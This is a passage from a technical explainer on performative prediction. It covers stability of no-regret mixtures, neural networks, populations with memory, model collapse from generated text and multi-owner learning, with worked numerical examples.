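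No one appears to have found a fast algorithm for either class by then. However, decades of failed attempts are now weaker evidence that none exists, because in October 2026 AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. The new algorithm is not fast in the sense used here, and Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), written after the refutation, still describes P versus NP as unsolved.

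### Mixing models

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, also by Farina and Perdomo, avoids both obstacles by letting the learner return a mixture, which is a random choice among several models. A mixture is stable if no single model would have improved on it. Stable mixtures exist for any distribution map if the loss is convex, and ordinary algorithms find them.

The result comes from online learning, where a learner repeatedly chooses a model, sees an example and incurs a loss. The learner's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight:

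Regret_T = Σ ℓ(z_t; θ_t) − min over θ of Σ ℓ(z_t; θ)

An algorithm is no-regret if Regret_T/T shrinks to zero as T grows, whatever the examples are. This must hold even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the next example. People who respond to a deployed model are a milder version of this opponent.

By the theorem, if a learner runs any deterministic no-regret algorithm for T rounds and then picks one of the T models at random, the mixture is stable with a gap of at most Regret_T/T.

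1. In each round t, the learner deploys θ_t and observes one example z_t from D(θ_t).
2. Choose any fixed alternative θ′. The mixture's average loss exceeds that of θ′ by the average, over all rounds, of the expected value of ℓ(z; θ_t) − ℓ(z; θ′) on data from D(θ_t).
3. Replace each expected value with the difference on the observed example, ℓ(z_t; θ_t) − ℓ(z_t; θ′). The past determines θ_t, and z_t is a fresh draw from D(θ_t), so the errors from this replacement average out to zero over repeated runs.
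4. By the definition of regret, the observed differences add up to at most Regret_T. Dividing by T gives the result.

Unlike the convergence proofs for a single model, this proof doesn't depend on comparing the data from one model with the data from another, so it holds however far or abruptly the data move.

Similarly, in game theory, a coarse correlated equilibrium is easy to compute but a Nash equilibrium is not. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over joint actions from which no player would gain by switching to a single fixed action. If all players use no-regret algorithms, their play approaches such an equilibrium.

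### Rates for gradient steps

Online gradient descent is REGD with one person per deployment and a shrinking step size. Let G be the greatest length of a gradient and W the greatest distance between two allowed models. If the loss is convex and the step size in round t is W/(G√t), the mixture's gap is at most

1.5GW/√T

When G and W are both 1, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes about 22,500 deployments. If the loss is strongly convex, a step size of 1/(γt) gives the faster rate described earlier, and reaching the same gap takes about 340 deployments when γ is also 1.

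Two of the most common losses, the squared loss in linear regression and the logistic loss, are not strongly convex unless the learner adds a penalty. For these, the paper suggests the online Newton step, which uses past gradients to adjust the step size in different directions. Its bound is proportional to d log T/T for d parameters and T deployments. With ten parameters and the other constants equal to 1, it needs about 43,000 deployments for a gap of 0.01, which is more than gradient steps need. It needs fewer only at higher accuracy. For a gap of 0.001, it needs about 530,000 deployments, while gradient steps need 2.25 million.

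### The flipping example with all past data

Retraining on all past data is also a no-regret algorithm when the loss is strongly convex. In the flipping example, this makes each new model the average of all outcomes so far. Starting from θ = 1, the first eight rounds are:

| Round | Model | Outcome | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.444 |
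| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.571 | 0 | 0.327 |

From the third round on, every other model is exactly ½, and the rest approach ½ from above. Half of the outcomes are 0 and half are 1, so the best single prediction for them is ½, with a loss of 0.25. The mixture's average loss is 0.275 after 100 rounds and 0.253 after 1,000, so the gap between it and the best single prediction's loss shrinks from 0.025 to 0.003.

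Randomising alone is not enough. Full retraining on the latest data alternates between 0 and 1, and an even mixture of these two models also produces half 0s and half 1s. But its loss is 1, because each model is always wrong about the outcome it causes, so the gap is 0.75.

In this example the mixture is also nearly optimal, since no model has a performative risk below 0.25, but this does not hold in general. Suppose that an outcome is 1 with exactly the probability that the model forecasts. A forecast of ½ is then stable, but its expected squared error of 0.25 is the highest possible, whereas forecasts of 0 and 1 have zero error. Perdomo's method for outcomes that respond to forecasts also relies on online algorithms and allows abrupt responses, but the forecasts it finds can be just as bad.

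### What changes from REGD

A bank that wants a stable mixture of models can keep using the REGD update, but it has to shrink the step size on the right schedule and store every model it deploys. At the end, it has to use a randomly chosen stored model for each applicant instead of always using the latest one. Two identical applicants may therefore get different decisions.

The theorem also assumes that the bank draws a model first and people then respond to that model. That order is plausible for students whose school acts on a particular prediction. But if applicants have to adjust their finances before the draw, they will respond to the mixture as a whole, and D(θ) doesn't describe that response.

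Stability is also a weaker guarantee for a mixture than for a single model. It means only that no single model fits the pooled data from all the draws better than the mixture does. On the data from one draw, another model may fit much better than the one drawn. In the flipping example, the outcome is 1 every time the bank draws ½, so a bank that retrained on those data alone would switch to 1 and start the loop again. The gap in this example also never reaches exactly zero, because only the model ½ has a loss as low as 0.25, and deploying it every time would make every outcome 1.

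### From a mixture back to one model

If ρ is at most 1 and the loss is strongly convex, the bank may be able to avoid randomising. Farina and Perdomo proved that it can replace certain mixtures with their average, the single model whose parameters are the averages of the parameters in the mixture. Let g(θ) be the average gradient of the loss at θ on the data that θ produces, which is the gradient that REGD estimates. The mixture has to satisfy

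E[g(θ)·(θ − θ′)] ≤ δ

for every alternative θ′, where the expectation is over the random draw of θ. Farina and Perdomo call such a mixture EVI-stable, after "expected variational inequality". Because a convex loss never falls below its tangents, every EVI-stable mixture is also stable in the ordinary sense, but not the other way round.

One of their examples illustrates the difference. Let θ lie between 0 and 1, let the outcome always be 2θ/3, and let the loss be half the squared error. A mixture that picks 0 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise has an average loss of 1/24. The best single model for the same outcomes is ½, which has the same loss, so the mixture is stable. Its average model is ¾, which isn't stable because it produces an outcome of ½. The only stable single model is 0. The mixture, though stable, isn't EVI-stable.

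For an EVI-stable mixture, the average model θ̄ has a gap of at most

δ + ½(εβ − γ)(E‖θ − θ*‖² + E‖θ − θ̄‖²)

where θ* is the model that best fits the data from θ̄. The term with εβ arises because the condition uses each model's own data, while the gap concerns the data from θ̄. The term with γ is the benefit of curvature, which makes the average model's loss lower than the average loss of the models in the mixture. When ρ is at most 1, curvature at least cancels the effect of the response, and the gap is no more than δ.

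For ρ below 1, Drusvyatskiy and Xiao had already shown that the average of the models from an online algorithm is stable. The newer result also covers ρ = 1. The cutting-plane algorithm can produce EVI-stable mixtures, and the computation it needs doesn't grow as ρ approaches 1. A small gap in loss can still leave the average model far from the stable one. With γ = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the distance is guaranteed to be at most 0.04 for ρ = 0.5, but at most 0.45 for ρ = 0.9.

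When the response is abrupt, averaging a mixture of models into a single model can destroy stability. In the flipping example, the average is close to ½, and any single model near ½ produces the same outcome every time.

### Why the loss must be convex

Farina and Perdomo give a second proof that stable mixtures exist, which makes the role of convexity clearer. The proof uses a game in which a learner picks a mixture, a critic names an alternative model, and the learner pays the critic the amount by which the mixture's average loss exceeds the alternative's. If the critic goes first, the learner can deploy the model the critic named and pay nothing. When the loss is convex, the minimax theorem implies that the critic gains no advantage from going second. The learner can therefore go first and still keep the payment as close to zero as it wants, by choosing a mixture that is close enough to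 stable.

With a non-convex loss, the critic can benefit from going second. In Farina and Perdomo's counterexample, θ again lies between 0 and 1, the outcome z always equals the deployed θ, and the loss is 1 − (z − θ)², which falls as the prediction gets further from the outcome. Since the outcome always matches the deployed model, every model has a loss of 1 on its own data, and so does every mixture.

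The critic can name 0, which lowers the loss on outcome z by z², or 1, which lowers it by (1 − z)². The average of these two reductions is at least ¼ for every z, so for any mixture, at least one of the two models lowers the loss by ¼ or more. No mixture is therefore even approximately stable, although the response is smooth and has a sensitivity of only 1.

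## Does it extend to neural networks, populations with memory and several model owners?

The classical guarantees for REGD assume that the loss is strongly convex in the model's parameters, that people respond only to the current model, and that one organisation's model causes the whole shift in the data. A bank violates the first assumption if it uses a neural network, the second if its applicants remember last year's model, and the third if it has competitors. Researchers have replaced each assumption, but the new guarantees usually require a stricter limit on how strongly people respond or establish a weaker kind of stability.

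### Neural networks

A neural network's loss isn't convex in its weights. The distance between two sets of weights is also a poor measure of how differently the two networks behave. For example, reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its predictions.

Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, therefore work with the model's predictions instead of its weights. They assume that the data depend on the model only through its predictions f(x), which also makes sense for models without a fixed list of weights, such as Wisconsin's decision trees. The squared loss ½(f(x) − y)² is strongly convex in f(x), however the model computes f(x).

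They also replace the earth mover's distance with the χ² divergence. This takes the relative change in how common each kind of example is, squares it, and averages the result over the population. If every kind of applicant becomes 10% more or less common, the divergence is 0.01. Their condition uses four constants:

- K is the sensitivity in predictions. The divergence between the data from two models is at most K times the mean squared difference between their predictions.
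- C limits how much rarer a deployed model can make any kind of applicant.
- M is the steepest slope of the loss in the prediction.
- c is the least curvature of the loss in the prediction, which is 1 for the squared loss above.

Full retraining multiplies the distance between two models' predictions by at most √(CK)·M/c, so it converges if this factor is below 1. The proof is a contraction argument like the one for parameters, but it requires the set of models to be convex, meaning that the average of any two allowed models' predictions can also be produced by an allowed model. Networks of a fixed size generally don't satisfy this.

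For such networks, Mofakhami and colleagues prove a weaker result for the squared loss. The factor doubles, and retraining gets only to within some distance of the stable predictions. This distance is small if the networks can closely approximate the average outcome for each set of features. In the conference version of their paper, they claimed convergence to a stable classifier without this qualification, and an erratum now refers readers to the corrected theorem.

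The χ² divergence is a stronger requirement than the earth mover's distance, but it is necessary for the proof. In the paper's counterexample, the model predicts ux/s, where u lies between 1 and 3 and s is a small constant. Deploying u moves everyone to x = su, and the loss is lowest when the prediction is 3.75. A new model u_next predicts u_next·u on these data, so retraining sets u_next = 3.75/u. Starting from 1.5, u alternates between 1.5 and 2.5 forever. A smaller s makes the data move less, but it also makes the predictions steeper in x, so retraining still cycles. The χ² condition excludes this example because the data from two different models don't overlap, which makes the divergence infinite.

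### The resampling experiment

To test the theorem, Mofakhami and colleagues invented a response called resample-if-rejected. An applicant's predicted risk f(x) lies between 0 and 1 − r, and the bank rejects the applicant with probability f(x) + r. A rejected applicant returns with features drawn at random from the original population. With squared loss, K and C are both 1/r and M is 1 − r. These values give the following factors.

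| r | Largest change in how common any kind of applicant is | Factor for a convex set of models | Factor for neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 9 | 18 |

The guarantee for networks holds only if r is above about 0.67. The bank then rejects at least two thirds of every kind of applicant, and its model can make each kind at most a third more or less common. The guarantee therefore still covers only fairly weak responses to the model.

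The experiment used the Kaggle credit data and a network with six hidden units. Rejected applicants kept features such as income and replaced their manipulable features with those of another randomly chosen applicant. Full retraining converged at r = 0.7 and r = 0.9, as the theorem predicts, and it also converged with 8, 16 and 32 hidden units. The researchers also tried r = 0.1 and r = 0.4, which the theorem does not cover.

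The simulated applicants change their features at random, whereas people who game a score would change them to lower it. The experiment also provides little evidence about REGD, because each retraining took many gradient steps, continuing until the loss had almost stopped changing.

### Gradient steps on a non-convex loss

Full retraining assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest loss, which can't be guaranteed for a large network. REGD needs only a gradient. Li and Wai (2024), in *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss*, analyse greedy deploy, which is REGD with one person per deployment, for any smooth loss. They replace stability with the weaker condition that the average gradient is close to zero on the data that results from deploying the model. If the loss is strongly convex and this gradient is exactly zero, the model is stable.

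One small step without sampling noise shows what to expect. Let g be the average gradient, η the step size, and L the most that the loss can change when an example moves by one unit.

1. The step lowers the loss on the current data by at least η‖g‖²/2.
2. It moves the parameters by η‖g‖, so the data move by at most εη‖g‖. This can raise the loss by at most Lεη‖g‖.
3. The performative risk therefore falls whenever ‖g‖ is above 2Lε. If the loss can't fall below some value, the learner must eventually reach a model with ‖g‖ of about 2Lε or less.

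Noise makes the steps longer but no more useful on average, so people respond to movement that doesn't improve the model. If σ is the typical size of the noise, the bound on ‖g‖² rises from (2Lε)² to roughly 2Lεσ. For L = σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the gradient is guaranteed to shrink only to about 0.14, instead of 0.02 without noise. Li and Wai prove bounds with this dependence on ε, and the remaining error shrinks as 1/√T over T steps. Lazy deploy, which takes several steps between deployments, reduces the effect of noise. Li and Wai report that experiments on synthetic and real data agree with the theory.

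The result has no threshold for ε, but a small gradient may not indicate a good fit. In the earlier example with loss 1 − (z − θ)² and z = θ, every model has a gradient of zero on its own data. REGD would therefore stay wherever it started, although each model is the worst possible fit to the data it produces.

### Populations with memory

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the distribution map with a transition map, which gives the new distribution from the previous one and the current model:

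d_t = Tr(d_{t−1}; θ_t)

Because the data can keep changing under a fixed model, stability now depends on both the model and the distribution. The distribution must stay the same while the bank keeps the model, and the model must be the best fit to that distribution. This rules out the false stability a bank sees if it collects data before anyone has reacted.

Brown and colleagues require the transition map to be sensitive to neither input:

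W₁(Tr(d; θ), Tr(d′; θ′)) ≤ εW₁(d, d′) + ε‖θ − θ′‖

Suppose two runs of the loop have data a distance w apart and models a distance v apart. After one round, the data are at most ε(w + v) apart, and the best fits to them are at most β/γ times as far apart as the data. The two new distances therefore sum to at most (ε + ρ)(w + v). Full retraining converges if ε + ρ < 1, whereas without memory ρ < 1 is enough.

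They use an example to show that the stricter limit is necessary. The outcome equals 1 + εy + εθ, where y is the previous outcome. With squared loss, each retraining multiplies the distance between successive models by 2ε. For ε = 0.6, the models go from 1 to 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and they keep growing. Without memory, the outcome would be 1 + 0.6θ and retraining would converge to 2.5.

This is because effects build up. If the learner kept the same θ, the outcome would settle at (1 + 0.6θ)/0.4, which moves by 1.5 for each unit of θ. In general, the long-run sensitivity is at most ε/(1 − ε), and the new condition is the classical one with ε/(1 − ε) in place of ε. The bound on the distance between stable and optimal models changes in the same way, from 2Lε/γ to 2Lε/(γ(1 − ε)), if we judge each model by its loss once the population has settled.

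### When memory only slows the response

Memory doesn't always make convergence harder. In another of their examples, a share q of the data reflects the current model and the rest stays as it was:

d_t = (1 − q)d_{t−1} + qD(θ_t)

When q is ½ or less and β = γ, the theorem doesn't apply no matter how weakly people respond, because the memory term alone uses up the allowed ε. But if we bound the two effects separately, each round of full retraining multiplies the distance between two runs by at most 1 − q(1 − ρ), where ρ now describes D(θ). This factor is below 1 whenever ρ is, so the classical threshold is enough. The long-run response here is D(θ) itself, and effects don't build up over rounds.

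A slow response can even help. In the published-estimate example with mean 10 − 1.5θ, full retraining overshoots by more each time if the population responds at once. If the data start with mean 10 and only a fifth of them update each round, retraining gives 10, 7, 5.5 and 4.75. Gradient steps of size 0.2 gave the same estimates in a population that responds at once, so in this example it makes no difference whether the learner or the population moves slowly.

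The 2020 workshop version by Brown and colleagues reports two simulations based on the Kaggle credit data. In one, 70% of the data reflected the current model and the rest carried over. In the other, three groups responded with different delays, so some people were always adapting to an outdated model. Full retraining converged much faster when the response was weak. When it was strong, the models began to cycle, which the researchers contrast with the simulation without memory. They conclude that full retraining is a poor choice when history matters a lot and people's response isn't smooth.

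A bank could instead wait for the population to settle before each retraining. Brown and colleagues prove that this takes on the order of log²(1/δ) rounds to get within a combined distance δ of the stable pair, compared with log(1/δ) for retraining every round, although the bank retrains less often. With k groups that respond at different speeds, waiting k rounds gives every group time to respond, and the two schedules need a similar number of rounds.

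The closest result for REGD itself is in *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* (Li and Wai, 2022). There, each example depends on the previous example as well as on the current model, and the learner takes one gradient step per example. The expected squared distance from the stable model still falls in proportion to 1/k after k steps, the same rate as without memory.

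### Outside changes

Data can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, a share α_t of the data in round t comes from an outside distribution P_t, and the rest responds to the model:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t)D(θ) + α_tP_t

Each round now has its own stable model, so the learner's target moves. If α is 0.2 and ρ is 0.5, the contraction factor for full retraining given earlier, (1 − α)ρ, is 0.4. If the target moves by 1 each round, the model can remain up to 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.67, from its target. A larger outside share lowers the contraction factor, so each retraining closes more of the gap, but it may also make the target move faster.

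The paper shows both effects in an experiment with records of 30,000 credit card customers, a model with 17 parameters and a simulated strategic response. When the outside data changed at random each round, full retraining and lazy deploy did better if its share shrank quickly. When the outside data stayed fixed, they did best if its share stayed large.

The paper proves a guarantee for RGD of the same form as the one for full retraining. In the setting without outside changes, the proof also allows the stable model to lie on the edge of the allowed set, which an earlier restriction ruled out. Greedy deploy has a weaker guarantee. Its average excess risk is guaranteed to vanish only if the target's movement per round shrinks faster than 1/t, and the researchers don't know whether a better analysis could remove this gap.

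Drift also changes how to choose step sizes. In a fixed environment, shrinking the steps averages out the noise, but under drift a learner with tiny steps falls behind the moving optimum. In *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021) bound the error by a noise term that grows with the step size η and a lag term that grows as η shrinks. They show that their guarantees hold essentially unchanged when the data respond to the model.

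The published estimate with ε = 0.5 shows the trade-off. Suppose outside events raise the stable estimate by 0.05 each round and each sample average has a standard deviation of 1.

| Step size η | Lag behind the stable estimate | Standard deviation from noise | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.14 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.32 | 1.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

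A step size of about 0.25 works best here. A bank in a changing market should therefore stop shrinking its steps at a point that depends on how fast the market changes.

Hardt adds that the effect of the starting model can fade even when the environment drifts. Suppose the average outcome is a signal plus b times the prediction, where both the signal and b can change over time, and the learner uses a penalty λ. If the size of b stays below 1 + λ by some margin, two learners with different starting models end up making the same predictions. In an environment that repeats, such as a yearly cycle, those predictions settle into a cycle too. But one can no longer calculate b from two rounds of retraining, because the signal may have changed between them.

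### Language models trained on generated text

A language model affects its own future training data when people publish text it generated. Researchers have found that repeated training on such text can make a model lose some of the variety in its data or degenerate in other ways. They call the worst outcome "model collapse". Hardt treats this as another case of retraining with a stable signal, which here comes from a high-quality source of text such as human writing.

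The model gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Let P* be these probabilities in the high-quality text, P_t those of the current model, and g the share of generated text in the next training set. If training reproduces the mixture exactly, then

P_next = (1 − g)P* + gP_t

Each round therefore multiplies the gap between the model and P* by g. With 90% generated text, the gap shrinks to a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds. If all the text is generated, g is 1 and the model doesn't change.

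The share of real text can shrink over time if it shrinks slowly enough that the shares add up to infinity. If the share in round t is 1/(t + 1), the gap after t rounds is 1/(t + 1) of the original, which goes to zero. If the share is 1/(t + 1)² instead, the gap never falls below half of the original.

Developers often keep their old data and add to it. Hardt shows that this makes convergence much slower when every round adds a fixed amount of real text and a fixed amount of generated text. Old generated text stays in the pool, so later models keep learning early models' errors. If real text makes up a share s of the additions, the gap after t rounds is proportional to t^(−s). With s = 0.1 and a starting pool as large as one round's additions, about 76% of the gap remains after 22 rounds, and shrinking it to a tenth would take more than ten billion rounds.

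These results explain why a modest amount of real text can stabilise training, but they leave out sampling error. Suppose a word makes up one in a thousand words and the next training set has a thousand generated words. There is a 37% chance that the word doesn't appear, and a model trained only on that set may never produce it again. Fresh human text would bring the word back. The claim that a model trained only on its own output stays unchanged therefore holds only with unlimited data. The results also describe full retraining, not single gradient steps.

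### Several model owners

If several banks lend to the same people, each bank's model affects the data of all the banks. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a bank that tightens its approval threshold, so that more applicants turn to its competitors. Owner i's data come from a distribution D_i(θ_1, …, θ_n) that depends on all n models.

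A set of models is stable if each owner's model has the lowest loss on the data that all the models together produce. In a Nash equilibrium, each owner's model has the lowest performative risk given the other owners' models, so each owner also takes into account how people respond to its own model. The same difference separates a stable model from an optimal one when there is only one owner.

Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2023), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, proved the first convergence results for this setting. As *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* reports, they showed that repeated retraining and gradient descent converge if every owner's loss is smooth and strongly convex and

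√(ρ_1² + … + ρ_n²) < 1

where ρ_i is owner i's own ratio, with its sensitivity measured against changes in all the models. If all the ratios are equal, each must be below 1/√n, so four owners need ratios below 0.5 and a hundred need ratios below 0.1.

For example, suppose n owners publish estimates of the same quantity, whose mean is 10 plus 0.3 times the sum of the estimates. If they all start from the same estimate θ, each round of full retraining replaces θ with 10 + 0.3nθ. One owner converges to about 14.3, and three owners converge to 100. With four owners, each round multiplies the distance from the stable estimate by 1.2, and the estimates grow without limit. This happens because the owners' effects add up, even though each owner's influence is unchanged. The condition is exact here because each ratio is 0.3√n, which makes the left side 0.3n.

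Zhang and colleagues study full retraining when each owner sees only a finite sample. Under a similar condition, they prove that the sampling errors in the models are approximately normal for large samples, with a variance that depends on the noise from all earlier rounds. An owner could use this result to put a margin of error on its model.

### From convergence to chaos

With several learners, the models can also behave in more complicated ways than converging or diverging. *Multi-agent performative prediction: From global stability and optimality to chaos* (Piliouras and Yu, 2023) describes one such behavior, chaos, in which the models never settle into a repeating pattern and tiny differences at the start lead to very different results.

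An invented example shows how adding owners can cause it. Let S be the sum of the published estimates, each between −1 and 1, and let the outcome be 1 − S²/8. If all n owners start from the same estimate θ and retrain fully, the next estimate is 1 − n²θ²/8.

| Owners | Next estimate | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 0.125θ² | Converges to 0.90 |
| 2 | 1 − 0.5θ² | Converges to 0.73 |
| 3 | 1 − 1.125θ² | Alternates between 0.99 and −0.10 |
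| 4 | 1 − 2θ² | Chaotic |

With four owners, starting estimates of 0.1 and 0.101 lead to 0.45 and 1.00 after ten rounds, so the owners couldn't predict their future models without knowing the starting point almost exactly.

Smaller updates prevent the chaos in this example. If the four owners take gradient steps of size 0.2 on the loss ½(z − θ)², their estimates converge to 0.5 from every shared starting point except −1. All four would have to take small steps, however, and a bank can't control how its competitors retrain.

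### No-regret learning with several owners or memory

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* extends its no-regret result to several owners with almost the same proof. If every owner runs a no-regret algorithm on its own data, the mixture of all rounds is stable, and its gap is at most the largest average regret of any owner. This holds for any number of owners and any strength of response. In the chaotic example, four owners start from 0.1 and each retrain on all past data. They then publish 0.98, 0.03, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.48, approaching 0.5.

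The mixture is over whole rounds, so all the owners must share one random draw. If the draw picks round 7, every owner must deploy its model from round 7. If competing banks each drew their own round, they could deploy a combination of models that never occurred during learning, and the guarantee wouldn't cover it.

With memory or outside drift, the paper guarantees only a stable sequence of models, not a final mixture. A sequence is stable if no single fixed model would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the data that actually appeared over all the rounds. Any no-regret algorithm achieves this, whatever the data depend on. But the bank can't simply stop retraining and draw from its old models, because people may now respond differently to an old model.

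A fixed model can also be a very low standard. Suppose an outcome rises by 1 in each of 100 rounds. The best fixed prediction is about 50, with an average squared error of about 833, so a sequence with that error meets the definition. Predicting the previous round's outcome would give an error of 1. When the environment drifts, the comparison with moving stable models in *Partially Performative Prediction* is more informative, although it requires stronger assumptions about how people respond.
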